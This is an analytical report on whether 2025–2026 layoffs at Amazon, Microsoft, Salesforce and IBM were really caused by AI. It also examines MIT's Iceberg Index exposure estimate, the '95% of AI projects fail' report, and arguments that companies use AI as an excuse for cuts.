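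Microsoft's headcount also suggests that the company didn't simply move money from wages to buildings. It reported about 228,000 employees in June 2025, before the July cuts. That was the same number as a year earlier, so hiring had made up for the May cuts. At least until then, Microsoft seems to have been replacing some kinds of employees with others, and Nadella wrote in his memo that the industry was paying more than ever for certain talent.

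Galetti's phrase about moving resources to the "biggest bets" supports the idea more directly than anything else in either company's statements. AI was plainly one of Amazon's largest bets, though she didn't say the bets were data centers.

### What each company attributed to AI

The table compares the companies' statements and results with the five things that "because of AI" can mean.

| Meaning | Amazon | Microsoft |
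|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Jassy denied this for the October 2025 cuts | Nadella described AI writing code but did not link it to the layoffs |
| The employer expects AI to do the work later | Jassy forecast a smaller office workforce but did not tie particular cuts to it | Nadella expected headcount to grow, with more output per employee |
| Money moves from wages to AI | Galetti wrote of shifting resources to the "biggest bets" | Nadella mentioned record investment and layoffs together, without saying that one led to the other |
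| AI takes away customers | Sales rose 12% in 2025 | Revenue rose about 15% in fiscal 2025 |
| AI is only a label | Amazon gave layers and bureaucracy as the main reasons | Microsoft gave organizational changes and layers as the main reasons |

Galetti's argument that AI requires a leaner company doesn't fit any of the five exactly. It resembles an expectation about the future, but she expected faster competition rather than software that would take over the eliminated jobs.

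It is hard to accuse either company of AI washing over these cuts, since neither gave AI as the main reason and Amazon CEO Andy Jassy explicitly rejected that explanation. Journalists, politicians and probably Challenger's own researchers linked the cuts to AI more firmly than the employers did.

It is fair to say that Amazon attributed some of the urgency behind its 2025 reorganization to AI, along with a reduction in its office workforce that it expected in the coming years. In 2025 Microsoft credited AI only with changing how its employees worked and where it invested, and gave other explanations for the 15,000 job cuts.

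## Did AI replace 4,000 support workers at Salesforce?

AI probably took over some of their work, but the figures Salesforce has published do not show that it replaced all 4,000. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, made a much more direct claim about AI than Amazon or Microsoft did. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said it needed thousands fewer support workers because AI was answering customers' questions. The company later said it had not laid off 4,000 people.

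### Benioff's claim

In an episode of the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* published on 29 August 2025, Benioff said he had cut the support team from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads" (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). AI had handled 1.5 million customer conversations and people about as many, with nearly identical satisfaction scores.

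VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025) makes clear that the 9,000 support workers were spread around the world, so the 4,000 isn't a count of American jobs. If Challenger recorded all 4,000 under AI, Salesforce accounts for about 7% of the AI total for 2025.

Two months earlier, Benioff had told a United Nations AI summit that the AI he had would not bring "some huge mass layoff of white collar workers", according to UC Today's *AI Agents Slash 4,000 Salesforce Jobs*. The two statements are compatible if most of the support jobs disappeared without layoffs, as Salesforce maintains.

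Salesforce's support team had shrunk by 44%, but support costs had fallen only 17% since the start of 2025, according to *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* (Shein, 2025). Some of the jobs may have gone too recently to affect the costs, or they may have been among the cheaper ones. Running the AI also costs money.

### What the support agent does

The software is called Agentforce. Salesforce sells it to other businesses for building AI agents, which are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks with little supervision. Salesforce added it to its own help website in October 2024, first for 200 customers and then for more people in stages.

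When a customer types a question about a Salesforce product, the agent writes an answer based on the company's help material and the customer's history and product use. It works around the clock in seven languages and now also answers the support phone line. Salesforce says the agent handles routine tasks that used to need a person and leaves harder requests to the support team.

At first, the agent passed only 1% of conversations to a person. Bernard Slowey, who runs digital customer support, told VentureBeat that his team was "literally high fiving each other" over that figure until they read the conversations. Customers had been asking for a person while the agent kept trying to help. Salesforce changed the system and the share rose to 5%.

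The company has published resolution rates, meaning the share of questions that the agent settles without a person, at several points since then.

| Date | Conversations so far | Resolved by the agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| April 2025 | 500,000 | 84% |
| July 2025 | 1 million | 85% |
| Late 2025 | 1.7 million | 76% |
| January 2026 | 2.6 million | 63% |
| Mid-2026 | 4.3 million | 70% |
| Later in 2026 | 5 million | 63% |

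The rate fell by about 20 percentage points as use grew. Salesforce may have given the agent harder questions or changed how it counts a resolution, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the agent got worse.

It is also unclear what counts as a resolution. Salesforce reported that the agent resolved 76% of questions and that 5% went to a support engineer, which leaves 19% unaccounted for. Customers may have given up on some of those. CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* notes that the 70% figure has not been independently audited, and advises buyers to ask how often customers come back with the same problem.

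### Did it do the work of 4,000 people?

Benioff argues that Salesforce needs roughly half as many support workers because AI handles half of the conversations. That follows only if the AI conversations would otherwise have gone to the support team, and most of them probably would not have.

In July 2025, Salesforce reported that the number of support cases had fallen by 5% since it introduced the agent, according to ITWeb. If the company needs staff in proportion to cases, that decline would justify a team of 8,550:

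9,000 × 0.95 = 8,550

This is a reduction of 450 people, about a ninth of what Benioff claimed. Cases may have fallen further by the time he spoke, and AI can also help the remaining staff work faster, but the gap is very large and Salesforce has not published figures that would explain it.

The most likely explanation is that a chat with the agent involves much less work than a support case. The help site gets more than 60 million visits a year, many presumably from people who once would have searched for an article but now ask the agent. The support team receives around two million requests a year. Even with a team of 5,000, that is only 400 per person, or fewer than two per working day, so a typical request must take hours of staff time. An agent could answer a million quick questions without taking over much of that work.

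*Benioff says AI replaced 4K customer service reps*, in FastForward, an investor's newsletter, suggested that Benioff might also have cut the team in response to pressure from activist shareholders, who buy stakes in a company and push it to change. Salesforce may also have had more support staff than it needed. In either case, AI could still have made it easier to cut a team that executives already wanted to shrink.

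### Where the 4,000 went

After the podcast, Salesforce told journalists that the agent had reduced the number of support cases and that it no longer needed to "actively backfill" support engineers' jobs, that is, replace people who left. It said it had moved hundreds of employees into professional services, sales and customer success, which helps customers get more out of the software. In January 2026, Salesforce (2026) wrote that the team had shrunk "through attrition and redeployment". The company also denied laying off 4,000 workers, according to Briefly's *Salesforce tries to soften the blow of AI's job theft*, a summary of an SFGATE article.

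Official notices are limited evidence, but they are consistent with this. Salesforce filed three WARN notices in 2025, covering 508 workers in California and Washington, according to Layoff Tracker. The largest, filed days after the podcast appeared, covered 262 people in San Francisco, of whom 161 worked in technology and product teams, 97 in administration and four in sales. In *Salesforce Lays Off 350+ Employees Across San Francisco, Washington State, and Ireland*, Semjonova (2025) therefore thought these layoffs were probably not part of the support cuts. Even if all 508 workers had been in support, they would be only about an eighth of the 4,000.

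But the notices miss many of the company's cuts. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Salesforce was eliminating more than 1,000 jobs, and the only notice from that spring covers 153 people. WARN notices also leave out employees in other countries.

Salesforce's accounts also suggest that it dismissed more people than the 508 workers listed in the notices. The company's forecast implied restructuring costs, including severance, of about $330 million for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Divided among 508 workers, that would be roughly $650,000 each, far too much for severance alone. Divided among 4,000, it would be $82,500 each, within the range of Amazon's severance charges per job. But the costs cover every department and may include other things, such as closing offices, so they don't prove that Salesforce dismissed thousands of support workers.

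Attrition would also have had to be high. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, then more than 3,000 people, a third of the original team, left voluntarily in about a year. That is possible in customer support, where turnover is often high, but Salesforce hasn't published the team's turnover. Salesforce may also have redeployed more people than its statement suggests. In a newspaper article that summer, Benioff wrote that the company was redeploying "thousands" of employees, and Salesforce had earlier hinted at plans to redeploy 4,500 support agents, according to March (2025), in *Salesforce Undergoes Mass Reskilling, Fills Over Half of New Roles*.

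Some redeployed employees had to learn a different job. Salesforce describes a support engineer, Ankita Piludaria, who moved to a team in India that persuades customers to renew their contracts. She had to learn about pricing and revenue targets, but her technical knowledge helped when customers gave technical problems as their reason for leaving. The examples Salesforce chose are all people who stayed at the company.

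### The company sells the product it credits

Benioff called Salesforce "customer zero" for its own support software, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*. So he had a commercial reason to credit the product with a large saving. When analysts asked him about the 4,000 jobs a few days later, he answered partly with a sales pitch, saying that Salesforce could reduce "everybody's support cost". Salesforce now offers a version of its help agent for $2 per resolution. By mid-2026, Agentforce was bringing in $1.2 billion a year.

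A former employee and a competitor provide some evidence against the claim. The former employee accused Benioff of lying and wrote in a widely shared LinkedIn post that the company's AI was "not ready for primetime". One post isn't strong evidence, especially from someone who no longer works there. ServiceNow, a rival, is a more useful comparison. According to Mitchell, industry observers pointed out that it had kept its headcount steady even though AI was deflecting 75% of its support queries. If so, a company can automate most support queries and still choose to keep its staff.

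Salesforce's customers report benefits, but mostly not job cuts. On Salesforce's earnings call in May 2026, James Schenck, who runs the credit union PenFed, said AI had shortened his call center's calls by 10% and would save nearly $1.6 million that year. He added that "we're not losing employees" because PenFed was handling more business with the same number of people. UCLA Health, a hospital system, called its chatbot a first experiment. Salesforce invited both customers to the call, so they were unlikely to be critical.

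The outside test that Salesforce cites has a similar weakness, because Salesforce commissioned it. In that test, the research firm Futurum ranked the help agent first among its competitors.

### Support, sales and reliability through 2026

Salesforce kept moving staff off answering support requests in 2026, but it did not give a new team size in its January and April accounts. On the May earnings call, Benioff said the agent had handled four million inquiries and was now handling twice as many as human staff (Salesforce, 2026). If staffing had followed that ratio, the team would have fallen well below 5,000, but he did not say it had.

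In August, Salesforce announced 133 more job cuts in California and Washington, its third round of the year. The Next Web's *Salesforce is cutting 133 more jobs. The filings don’t mention AI* (2026) reported that the 59 positions in Washington included technical support engineers, software engineers and executives. Salesforce did not cite AI as a reason in its notices, but it told Washington State that it was not contracting the work out.

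As its support staff shrank, Salesforce added salespeople. It was already hiring people to sell its AI products when it cut more than 1,000 jobs in February 2025. In January 2026, it wrote that it was adding thousands of jobs in sales and professional services. Benioff said that May that Salesforce was "mostly expanding only in one area", sales. He explained that AI agents could answer customers and identify promising buyers, but were "not exactly doing" the selling.

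According to SightsIn Plus, senior leaders at Salesforce acknowledged that reliability problems had made them less confident in large language models, the kind of AI that writes the agent's answers. The models sometimes failed to follow complex instructions. In its annual report, Salesforce (2026) described a product that combines a language model with "deterministic logic", meaning fixed rules that produce the same result every time. Such a rule can ensure, for example, that the software always checks a customer's identity before changing an account. Klarna partly rebuilt its support team after its own cuts, but there is no sign that Salesforce did so because of these problems.

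### IBM and the jobs that grew elsewhere

IBM made a similar but smaller claim. In May 2025, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told *The Wall Street Journal* that AI agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human-resources employees. He said IBM's total employment had still risen, because the savings let it hire more programmers and salespeople. IBM also sells AI agents, so Krishna, like Benioff, had a commercial interest in making the claim.

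Challenger doesn't seem to have counted the IBM jobs when Krishna spoke about them, since its AI count for the year was still zero at the end of that month. Krishna, IBM's chief executive, had said in an interview that software was already doing the work of about 200 people, but he didn't announce a layoff. CNBC still named IBM in its article about the AI count.

Salesforce's total workforce also grew. It rose from 76,453 in January 2025 to 83,334 a year later, or 9%, according to Stock Analysis' *Salesforce Employees* (2026). If the support team lost about 4,000 people over roughly the same period, the rest of the company must have gained nearly 11,000:

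6,881 + 4,000 = 10,881

Some of them were former support workers. Others came with Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce bought during the year, so the increase overstates how many people Salesforce hired.

A company's workforce can grow in this way because AI does some kinds of work much better than others. When software makes support cheaper, the company can spend the savings on work that still needs people. It may need more people for that work, as Salesforce did when it hired salespeople to sell the software. Whether total headcount rises depends mostly on how fast the business is growing. Salesforce's revenue was up 13% in the quarter before the May call. A company with flat sales that automated the same work would have fewer other jobs for its support staff and less reason to hire.

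AI can also slow hiring in departments that never announce a cut. Benioff said that Salesforce's engineering headcount had stayed mostly flat at about 15,000 for roughly two years because AI made the engineers more efficient. That account includes no job losses, but a growing software company would normally have hired more engineers.

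## What does the MIT figure of 11.7% measure?

The 11.7% is the estimated share of US wages paid for skills that existing AI tools could technically perform, worth about $1.2 trillion. It comes from *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at MIT, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and other institutions. The index measures exposure, the share of a job's tasks or skills that AI could technically perform, and does not forecast job losses. CNBC reported the figure in the same article as Challenger's count of 54,836 job cuts attributed to AI, but the index uses no layoff data, so it cannot confirm that AI caused those cuts.

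### From skills to wages

The researchers first built a model of the workforce, with 151 million simulated workers in 923 occupations and about 3,000 counties. Each worker's skills come from O*NET, a Labor Department database that rates, for each occupation, the importance of activities such as analyzing data, skills such as programming and fields of knowledge such as accounting. The ratings are based on worker surveys and analysts' judgments.

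They then cataloged more than 13,000 AI tools from the workflow service Zapier, the directory OpenTools, and programs using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. The researchers used a language model to predict which skills each tool could perform, based on its description. They gave the model examples from 600 occupations, kept 300 others to check its predictions, and reviewed the results by hand. They count a skill as automatable if a language model can use existing tools to perform the relevant tasks.

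To score an occupation, they weight each skill by its importance, its prevalence and how far AI can automate it. The result is a percentage between 0 and 100, which they combine with official data on pay and employment. The paper describes this calculation only in words, but a natural reading is:

Occupation's exposure = sum of (skill weight × automatability) ÷ sum of skill weights

Exposed wages = occupation's exposure × its total wages

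National index = exposed wages in all occupations ÷ total wages in all occupations

Here the skill weight combines importance and prevalence. Suppose a payroll clerk earns $50,000 a year and uses four skills (all the numbers are invented):

| Skill | Weight | Automatability | Exposure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Entering and checking hours | 30% | 0.8 | 24% |
| Calculating pay and deductions | 30% | 0.5 | 15% |
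| Answering employees' questions | 25% | 0.2 | 5% |
| Settling disputes with managers | 15% | 0.0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **44%** |

The clerk's exposure is 44%, or $22,000 of the salary. A town with 1,000 such clerks has $22 million of exposed wages. If the town also employs 2,000 nurses who earn $90,000 each and have an exposure of 5%, they add $9 million. The town's index is then:

($22 million + $9 million) ÷ ($50 million + $180 million) = 13.5%

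The 11.7% is the same kind of calculation for the whole country. The project can also simulate how workers and employers might respond to AI, using Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer, but Chopra and colleagues left those results for a later paper. They call the published index a baseline that makes no assumptions about adoption. However, an appendix lists the likelihood of adoption as one of the index's components, without describing any data for it.

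### Why 11.7% of wages is not 11.7% of jobs

In the invented town, AI could perform skills worth 13.5% of wages but could not do any job completely. The 13.5% weights workers by pay. If each worker counted equally, average exposure would be 18%, because the clerks have the most exposed work and the lowest pay.

An index of 11.7% could mean that AI can do 11.7% of everyone's work, or that it can do all the work of people who earn 11.7% of wages and none of anyone else's. The project's FAQ, MIT's *The Iceberg Index*, explains that a score of 12% refers to an occupation's wage value, "not 12% of jobs".

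PC Gamer reported that the 11.7% equaled 17.7 million jobs. That number is 11.7% of the 151 million workers in the model, but the paper does not make this conversion.

Even the clerks' 44% would mean 440 layoffs only if the software needed no supervision, the employer could divide the remaining work neatly among 560 people, and the amount of payroll work didn't grow. The employer could also keep all 1,000 clerks and have them spend more time on disputes. Chopra and colleagues say that financial analysts, for example, will not disappear even if AI can process many of their documents. They write that the index "does not predict job losses, adoption timelines, or net employment effects", and compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows the places at risk but not when an earthquake will happen.

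Challenger's count depends on what employers announce in a given period, while the index depends on what workers do and what tools exist. The AI count jumped in October 2025 without any comparable change in American workers' skills. The index would still have been 11.7% if employers had attributed no cuts to AI in 2025, or a million. The figure makes it more plausible that AI could do some of the work in the jobs employers cut, but it doesn't show that AI did any of it.

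The paper also states that more than 100,000 job losses in 2025 "were linked to AI restructuring", but gives no source in that passage. That figure is nearly twice Challenger's count for the full year. The paper includes it as background and did not calculate it from the index, so it is not an independent check on Challenger's count either.

Smith (2025), in *Fortune*'s *MIT report*, introduced another misunderstanding by writing that AI was "advanced and cheap enough" to perform this work and that the study covered tasks AI could do at a competitive cost. The index includes what employers pay people, but it does not compare that with the cost of using AI. MIT lists economic incentives among the things the index leaves out. A tool that can do the clerk's $22,000 of work could still cost an employer $30,000 a year to install and supervise.

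### The 2.2% for technology work

Chopra and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure, the Surface Index, for computing and technology occupations. It comes to 2.2% of national wages, or about $211 billion. The 11.7% figure also includes office work such as administration, finance and professional services, but not physical work by robots.

The researchers produced the 2.2% figure by applying the same test of technical capability to occupations where they knew people were already using AI heavily. They did not measure how much technology work AI was doing, although the paper's abstract describes the figure as "visible AI adoption" and Gizmodo's *MIT Report Claims 11.7% of U.S. Labor Can Be Replaced* also presented it as current adoption. We therefore cannot use the gap between 2.2% and 11.7% to estimate how much automation is still to come.

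The dollar amounts also raise questions. The researchers associate the $211 billion with 1.9 million technology workers, which works out to about $111,000 each. That looks more like a full salary than the exposed part of one, so the 2.2% may be close to those workers' entire pay. The larger figure has a different problem:

$1.2 trillion ÷ $9.4 trillion = 12.8%

The paper values the whole labor market at approximately $9.4 trillion, so $1.2 trillion should be 12.8% of it, not 11.7%. The researchers describe 11.7% as an average of index values, which could explain the difference if they averaged the states without weighting them by size. This small discrepancy is another reason not to treat the index as precise to a tenth of a percentage point.

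### States and industries

Technology exposure is highest in Washington State, at 4.2%, followed by Virginia and California. Delaware, South Dakota and Utah rank above California on the broader index because finance and administration make up more of their exposed work. Tennessee's score rises from 1.3% for technology exposure to 11.6% on the broader index. The researchers say manufacturing states may be preparing for robots in factories while overlooking the office staff who schedule production, keep accounts and coordinate suppliers.

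The state rankings depend on small differences. The paper's broad scores for Tennessee, Ohio, Iowa and Virginia all fall between 11.3% and 12.5%. Ohio's score appears as 11.8% in one passage and 11.34% in another, a gap equal to about 40% of that range.

The researchers also measured how concentrated each state's exposure is by industry. They used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each industry's share of the total. On its usual scale, a state with all its exposure in one industry would score 10,000, and a state with its exposure split equally among ten industries would score 1,000. Iowa scores 1,463 and Delaware, where finance dominates, scores 1,741. Those scores are equivalent to equal splits among about 6.8 and 5.7 industries, so even the "concentrated" states are fairly diversified.

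### What the validation tested

Chopra and colleagues ran two checks against outside data. In the first, they used O*NET to identify occupations with similar skills and compared these with the moves workers make between occupations. They report that 85% of common career moves were between occupations their method had rated highly similar. A caption in the same paper instead gives 85% as the share of highly similar pairs that matched actual career moves. Either result would suggest that the skill profiles describe occupations reasonably well, but neither shows what AI can do.

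The second check compared the Surface Index with the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use the AI model Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also gave the project free use of its models. The researchers sorted the states into leading, middle and trailing groups on each measure, and 69% of states fell into the same group on both. The leading and trailing groups had 13 states each, leaving about 25 in the middle, so two unrelated rankings would agree on about 37% of states by chance. The match is clearly better than that, although five of the 13 leading states and four of the 13 trailing states did not match.

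This check covers only technology occupations, the source of the 2.2%. Nobody has tested the 11.7% in the same way, and the researchers acknowledge that patterns in technology may not apply elsewhere. They also argue that their index can identify exposure before adoption, because it was higher than actual usage in 18% of states and lower in 13%. That is a difference of two or three states.

They also cite the index's weak relationship with ordinary economic statistics as support. GDP, income and unemployment each explain less than 5% of the differences between states on the broad index. Chopra, the lead author, calls this a measurement failure in the older statistics in *AI Automates Skills, Not Jobs. Our Metrics Have Not Caught Up* (2026). That may be so, but an index full of random errors would also correlate weakly with GDP, so the weak correlation doesn't show that the index is accurate.

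### Does a tool's existence mean it can do the work?

The method's main weakness is that it infers AI's skills from the tools available. A program that extracts figures from invoices may count toward a bookkeeping skill whether it makes one mistake in a thousand invoices or one in ten. Chopra and colleagues distinguish their index from tests of how well AI performs professional tasks, and plan to include such tests later. They argue that their approach has a practical advantage, because a model can do well on a test but have no effect on anyone's work until a company builds it into a usable product.

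The researchers also assume that if AI can perform a skill in one occupation, it can perform it in others. Summarizing a sales call and summarizing a patient's history may look like the same skill in a database, though mistakes in the second can be far more dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption makes the index an upper bound. They also call their estimates conservative, because they count available tools rather than everything the most advanced models can do. These descriptions concern different sources of error, and they do not establish which is larger.

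Gizmodo objected that people constantly work outside their job descriptions, deal with exceptions and handle the social side of a job. O*NET partly accounts for this, since it surveys people who do the work and includes skills beyond technical ones. But it describes a typical worker in each occupation and can't include every improvised task. Chopra's general reply to this kind of criticism is that AI automates skills rather than jobs, and that the index is meant to detect changes inside jobs before employment figures move. This is a reasonable defense of measuring exposure, but it also implies that the 11.7% should not be read as a count of replaceable workers.

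Weighting by wages also assumes that a worker's pay can be divided among skills according to their importance and prevalence. An employer may pay the payroll clerk mainly for the judgment needed to settle disputes, even if settling them takes little of the week. In that case the automatable skills would be worth less than $22,000.

Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) reported in April that a separate team at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had used 11,500 tasks from the Labor Department's database to measure directly whether AI could produce usable work. The study came after the Iceberg Index but is not an update of it. The researchers compared AI's advance to a "rising tide" rather than a "crashing wave", meaning broad and gradual change instead of sudden job losses in particular sectors.

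### Earlier and later versions

Chopra and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 29 October 2025 and a revised one in late November. The revision changed "Workforce Exposure" in the title to "Skills-centered Exposure", which is a better description, but kept the figures of 2.2% and 11.7%. MIT Media Lab's *Project Iceberg* page gives the same figures and no newer estimate. They therefore describe the tools available in 2025. AI has improved considerably since then, so the same method would probably produce a higher number today.

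An earlier estimate from the project was about twice as large. In July 2025, *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) cited Project Iceberg for "latent automation exposure" of $2.3 trillion and 39 million positions. The paper published that autumn put the exposure at $1.2 trillion. The earlier figure may have included robots or future tools, but neither publication explains the change. The earlier estimate also converted exposure into positions, which the later paper does not do.

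### The MIT report on failed AI projects

*The GenAI Divide* is also the source of the claim that 95% of organizations get no return from AI, which Gizmodo used to argue that AI was a scapegoat for layoffs. Ramesh Raskar co-wrote both that report and the Iceberg Index paper. The two don't contradict each other, since a tool may be able to perform a task without increasing a company's profits.

For the 95% report, Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects between January and June 2025. They asked about AI systems built for a particular business task and found that:

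- 60% of organizations had evaluated such a system
- 20% had tried one in a pilot project
- 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit

The 95% covers every organization outside the last group, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who examined the report, pointed out that a quarter of the organizations that tried a system succeeded with it (5 ÷ 20 = 25%). Gizmodo wrote that 95% of organizations that had launched AI initiatives saw no return, and the Office of Rep. Foushee (2025) wrote that 95% of the pilots studied never got past testing. Neither statement matches these figures, but the report itself encouraged the confusion by using the phrase "95% failure rate".

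The sample is also very small. Wiblin thinks the 5% came from the interviews alone, in which case it represents two or three organizations out of 52. The more encouraging 25% would then be the same two or three out of about ten that ran pilots, so it would be no more reliable. The figures leave out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which 40% of organizations had successfully adopted. Wiblin also objects that all four authors were working on AI agents, the kind of technology the report recommends as the solution.

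Even if the 95% figure were reliable, it would not show that employers were wrong to cite AI for layoffs in 2025. The research ended in June, before most of these layoffs were announced. Challenger recorded only 75 AI-attributed cuts in the first half of the year. An employer that cites AI may also be cutting jobs because of savings it expects but has not yet made.

The report's findings on employment are more relevant to the layoff count than its 95% figure. Challapally and colleagues found few layoffs overall, but some companies had cut between 5% and 20% of their customer support and administrative processing work. Executives were reluctant to discuss the details. The most successful companies saved money mainly by spending less on outside agencies and contractors, including savings of $2 million to $10 million a year on outsourced customer service and document processing. A company that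 ends such a contract has no job cuts of its own to announce. If the contractor then lays off staff, it may well cite the lost contract as the reason, and Challenger would then have no grounds to attribute those cuts to AI.

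## Were overhiring, inflation and tariffs the real causes?

Overhiring and pressure to cut costs probably caused some of the 54,836 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025. Inflation and tariffs are less convincing causes, because technology companies made about 93% of those cuts and both problems probably affected other industries more. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the cuts would have happened without AI. Economists who suspect AI washing have based their arguments mostly on incentives and national statistics.

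### The case for AI washing

Fabian Stephany, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told CNBC in October 2025 that companies were "scapegoating" AI, according to Slashdot's *Is AI Responsible for Job Cuts*. Resultsense's *Companies Blame AI for Job Cuts* (2025) reports that he thought many had "significantly overhired" during the pandemic and were now carrying out a "market clearance". Managers who would once have had to admit a miscalculation could now blame AI and appear innovative.

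CNBC's December article set Stephany's remarks beside Challenger's AI count, but 思瀚 (2025), in *AI成2025年美国裁员潮推手?*, a Chinese summary of the article, notes that the quotation came from an earlier interview. Challenger's AI count for the year was only about 17,400 at the end of September. Two-thirds of the final total came later, so Stephany can't have been judging most of the cuts that CNBC cited.

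The consultancy Oxford Economics reached a similar view on 7 January 2026, a day before Challenger's year-end report. It wrote in *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) that companies "don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale". Ben May, the consultancy's director of global macro research, suspected that some companies were presenting layoffs as good news by pointing to technology instead of past overhiring, CBS News reported. According to ITPro's *Businesses aren't laying off staff because of AI*, the consultancy thought companies were also hiding weak demand.

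Oxford Economics pointed out that employers had attributed about 245,000 cuts to market and economic conditions through November, against 55,000 to AI. AI was therefore a minor stated reason. But if employers' explanations are unreliable, the comparison can't establish how many cuts AI caused, because some AI cuts may be among the 245,000. The consultancy also argued that productivity growth should have accelerated if companies were automating large numbers of jobs, and it had not. That is a reasonable test for mass automation, but not for Challenger's count. Even if software had replaced all 54,836 workers, they would have made up about 0.03% of the labor force, far too few to affect national productivity.

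Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs called AI "a little bit of a front and an excuse" and didn't find the big layoff announcements credible. But she told The Irish Times that AI was enabling much of the decline in hiring, because people could do slightly more with less.

Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a research center, described the incentive most fully. She told Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, that companies had struggled with tariffs, lower immigration and uncertain policy. She said a chief executive would not tell shareholders "I'm a really bad CEO", but would say that the world was changing and the company had to adapt.

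Critics also disagree about what counts as AI washing. According to Zillman, the research firm Forrester includes layoffs that companies make too early because they expect savings from AI. Under that definition, executives who sincerely expect software to take over the work are AI washing if they cut jobs before the software is ready. Tom's Hardware reports that companies announcing AI-related layoffs rarely had a mature AI system to fill the jobs, which is evidence that the cuts were premature but not necessarily that they were dishonest.

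### Do investors reward companies that cite AI?

Share prices provide little evidence for Andy Challenger's remark, in his firm's report on January 2026 job cuts, that the market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention" AI.

Clifford (2025) reports in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* that Goldman Sachs analysts linked recent layoff announcements to earnings reports and share prices. Most of the increase in announcements came from companies that gave "benign" reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation. Investors used to welcome such explanations, but these companies' shares fell by an average of 2%.

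The *Financial Times* examined AI-related job cuts over the year to August 2026, in an article that *The Irish Times* reprinted. Share prices rose the next day after fewer than half of the announcements. Over the following 30 trading days, the companies did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy stock index. Many of them were software companies whose shares had already fallen in a sell-off over AI, so the layoffs may not have caused the poor performance.

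CNBC followed 23 S&P 500 companies that had tied layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, by an average of about 25%, according to Briefs (2026). TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026) took this as a sign that investors had stopped believing the companies. This is weak evidence because, if each share were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 13 of the 23 would fall about a third of the time. The 25% average also leaves out the ten companies whose shares had not fallen. The companies announced their layoffs on different dates, so some shares had much longer to fall than others.

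Mark Ma, a business researcher, and his colleagues analyzed a larger sample of hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. Ma wrote in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that the average share-price return on AI-related layoffs was close to zero. Shares of a few companies, including Block, jumped.

Executives could still have a financial reason to cite AI. They may hope their shares will do as well as Block's, whatever the average. They may also think a different explanation would hurt their shares more. A company whose shares don't move when it cites AI might have seen them fall if it had admitted to weak sales. Goldman's results hint at this, because shares of companies that cited restructuring fell by more than the 2% average. A proper test would compare similar companies that made similar cuts but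 gave different reasons.

### What managers admit

The most direct evidence of AI washing comes from a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume.org, a careers website. According to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, 59% said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints.

The survey result doesn't mean that 59% of AI-attributed cuts had other causes. Managers can emphasize AI without inventing its role, and the question also covered hiring freezes, which Challenger does not count. Hiring managers don't usually write the announcements that Challenger reads. A few very large employers, such as Amazon, account for most of its AI count, and the views of 1,000 managers at ordinary companies may tell us little about them.

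Only 9% of the same managers said AI had fully replaced certain jobs, according to Conffab's *The Great Turnover* (2026), while 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires and another 45% saw little or no effect. Yet AI and automation tied with reorganization as the main reason for layoffs planned in 2026, at 17% each, just ahead of budget constraints at 15%. Since most of the managers admitted to stressing AI for effect, the 17% may be too high as well.

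Ma cites an Atlanta Federal Reserve study in which about 90% of executives said AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. That makes widespread replacement of workers unlikely, but it is compatible with Challenger's figures, because even if only one company in ten had benefited, that would be more than enough employers to account for 54,836 cuts.

### Overhiring during the pandemic

There is good evidence that employers hired heavily and held on to staff after the pandemic began. Challenger, Gray & Christmas data show that announced hiring plans averaged 2.1 million a year from 2020 to 2022, about twice the 2016 to 2019 average. Announced job cuts fell to 321,970 in 2021, the fewest since 1990. Gary Cohn, IBM's vice chairman and a former economic adviser to President Trump, said companies had been "hoarding labor" because they feared they couldn't attract or keep people.

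By 2025 the industries that had grown with online shopping and remote work were making large job cuts. Andy Challenger told CFO Dive that warehousing and retail, like technology, "seem to be coming back to reality" after the pandemic. Chris Martin, who leads economic research at the jobs website Glassdoor, attributed layoffs at healthy companies partly to the competition for workers a few years earlier.

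Warehousing and retail companies together announced 188,306 job cuts in 2025, but all industries outside technology attributed only about 3,800 cuts to AI, so most of these companies cut jobs without blaming AI. If employers that had overhired were using AI as an excuse, they were mainly technology companies, which could make that claim most believably but also had the most opportunity to use AI.

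Overhiring better explains which industries cut jobs than when they cut them. The hiring boom was over by the end of 2022, but employers cited AI for no cuts in the first five months of 2025 and for 31,039 that October. A company whose only problem was overhiring could have dismissed the extra staff in 2023, and many did. Something else must explain the delay, such as slow decisions, a new need for money or a new ability to manage with fewer people.

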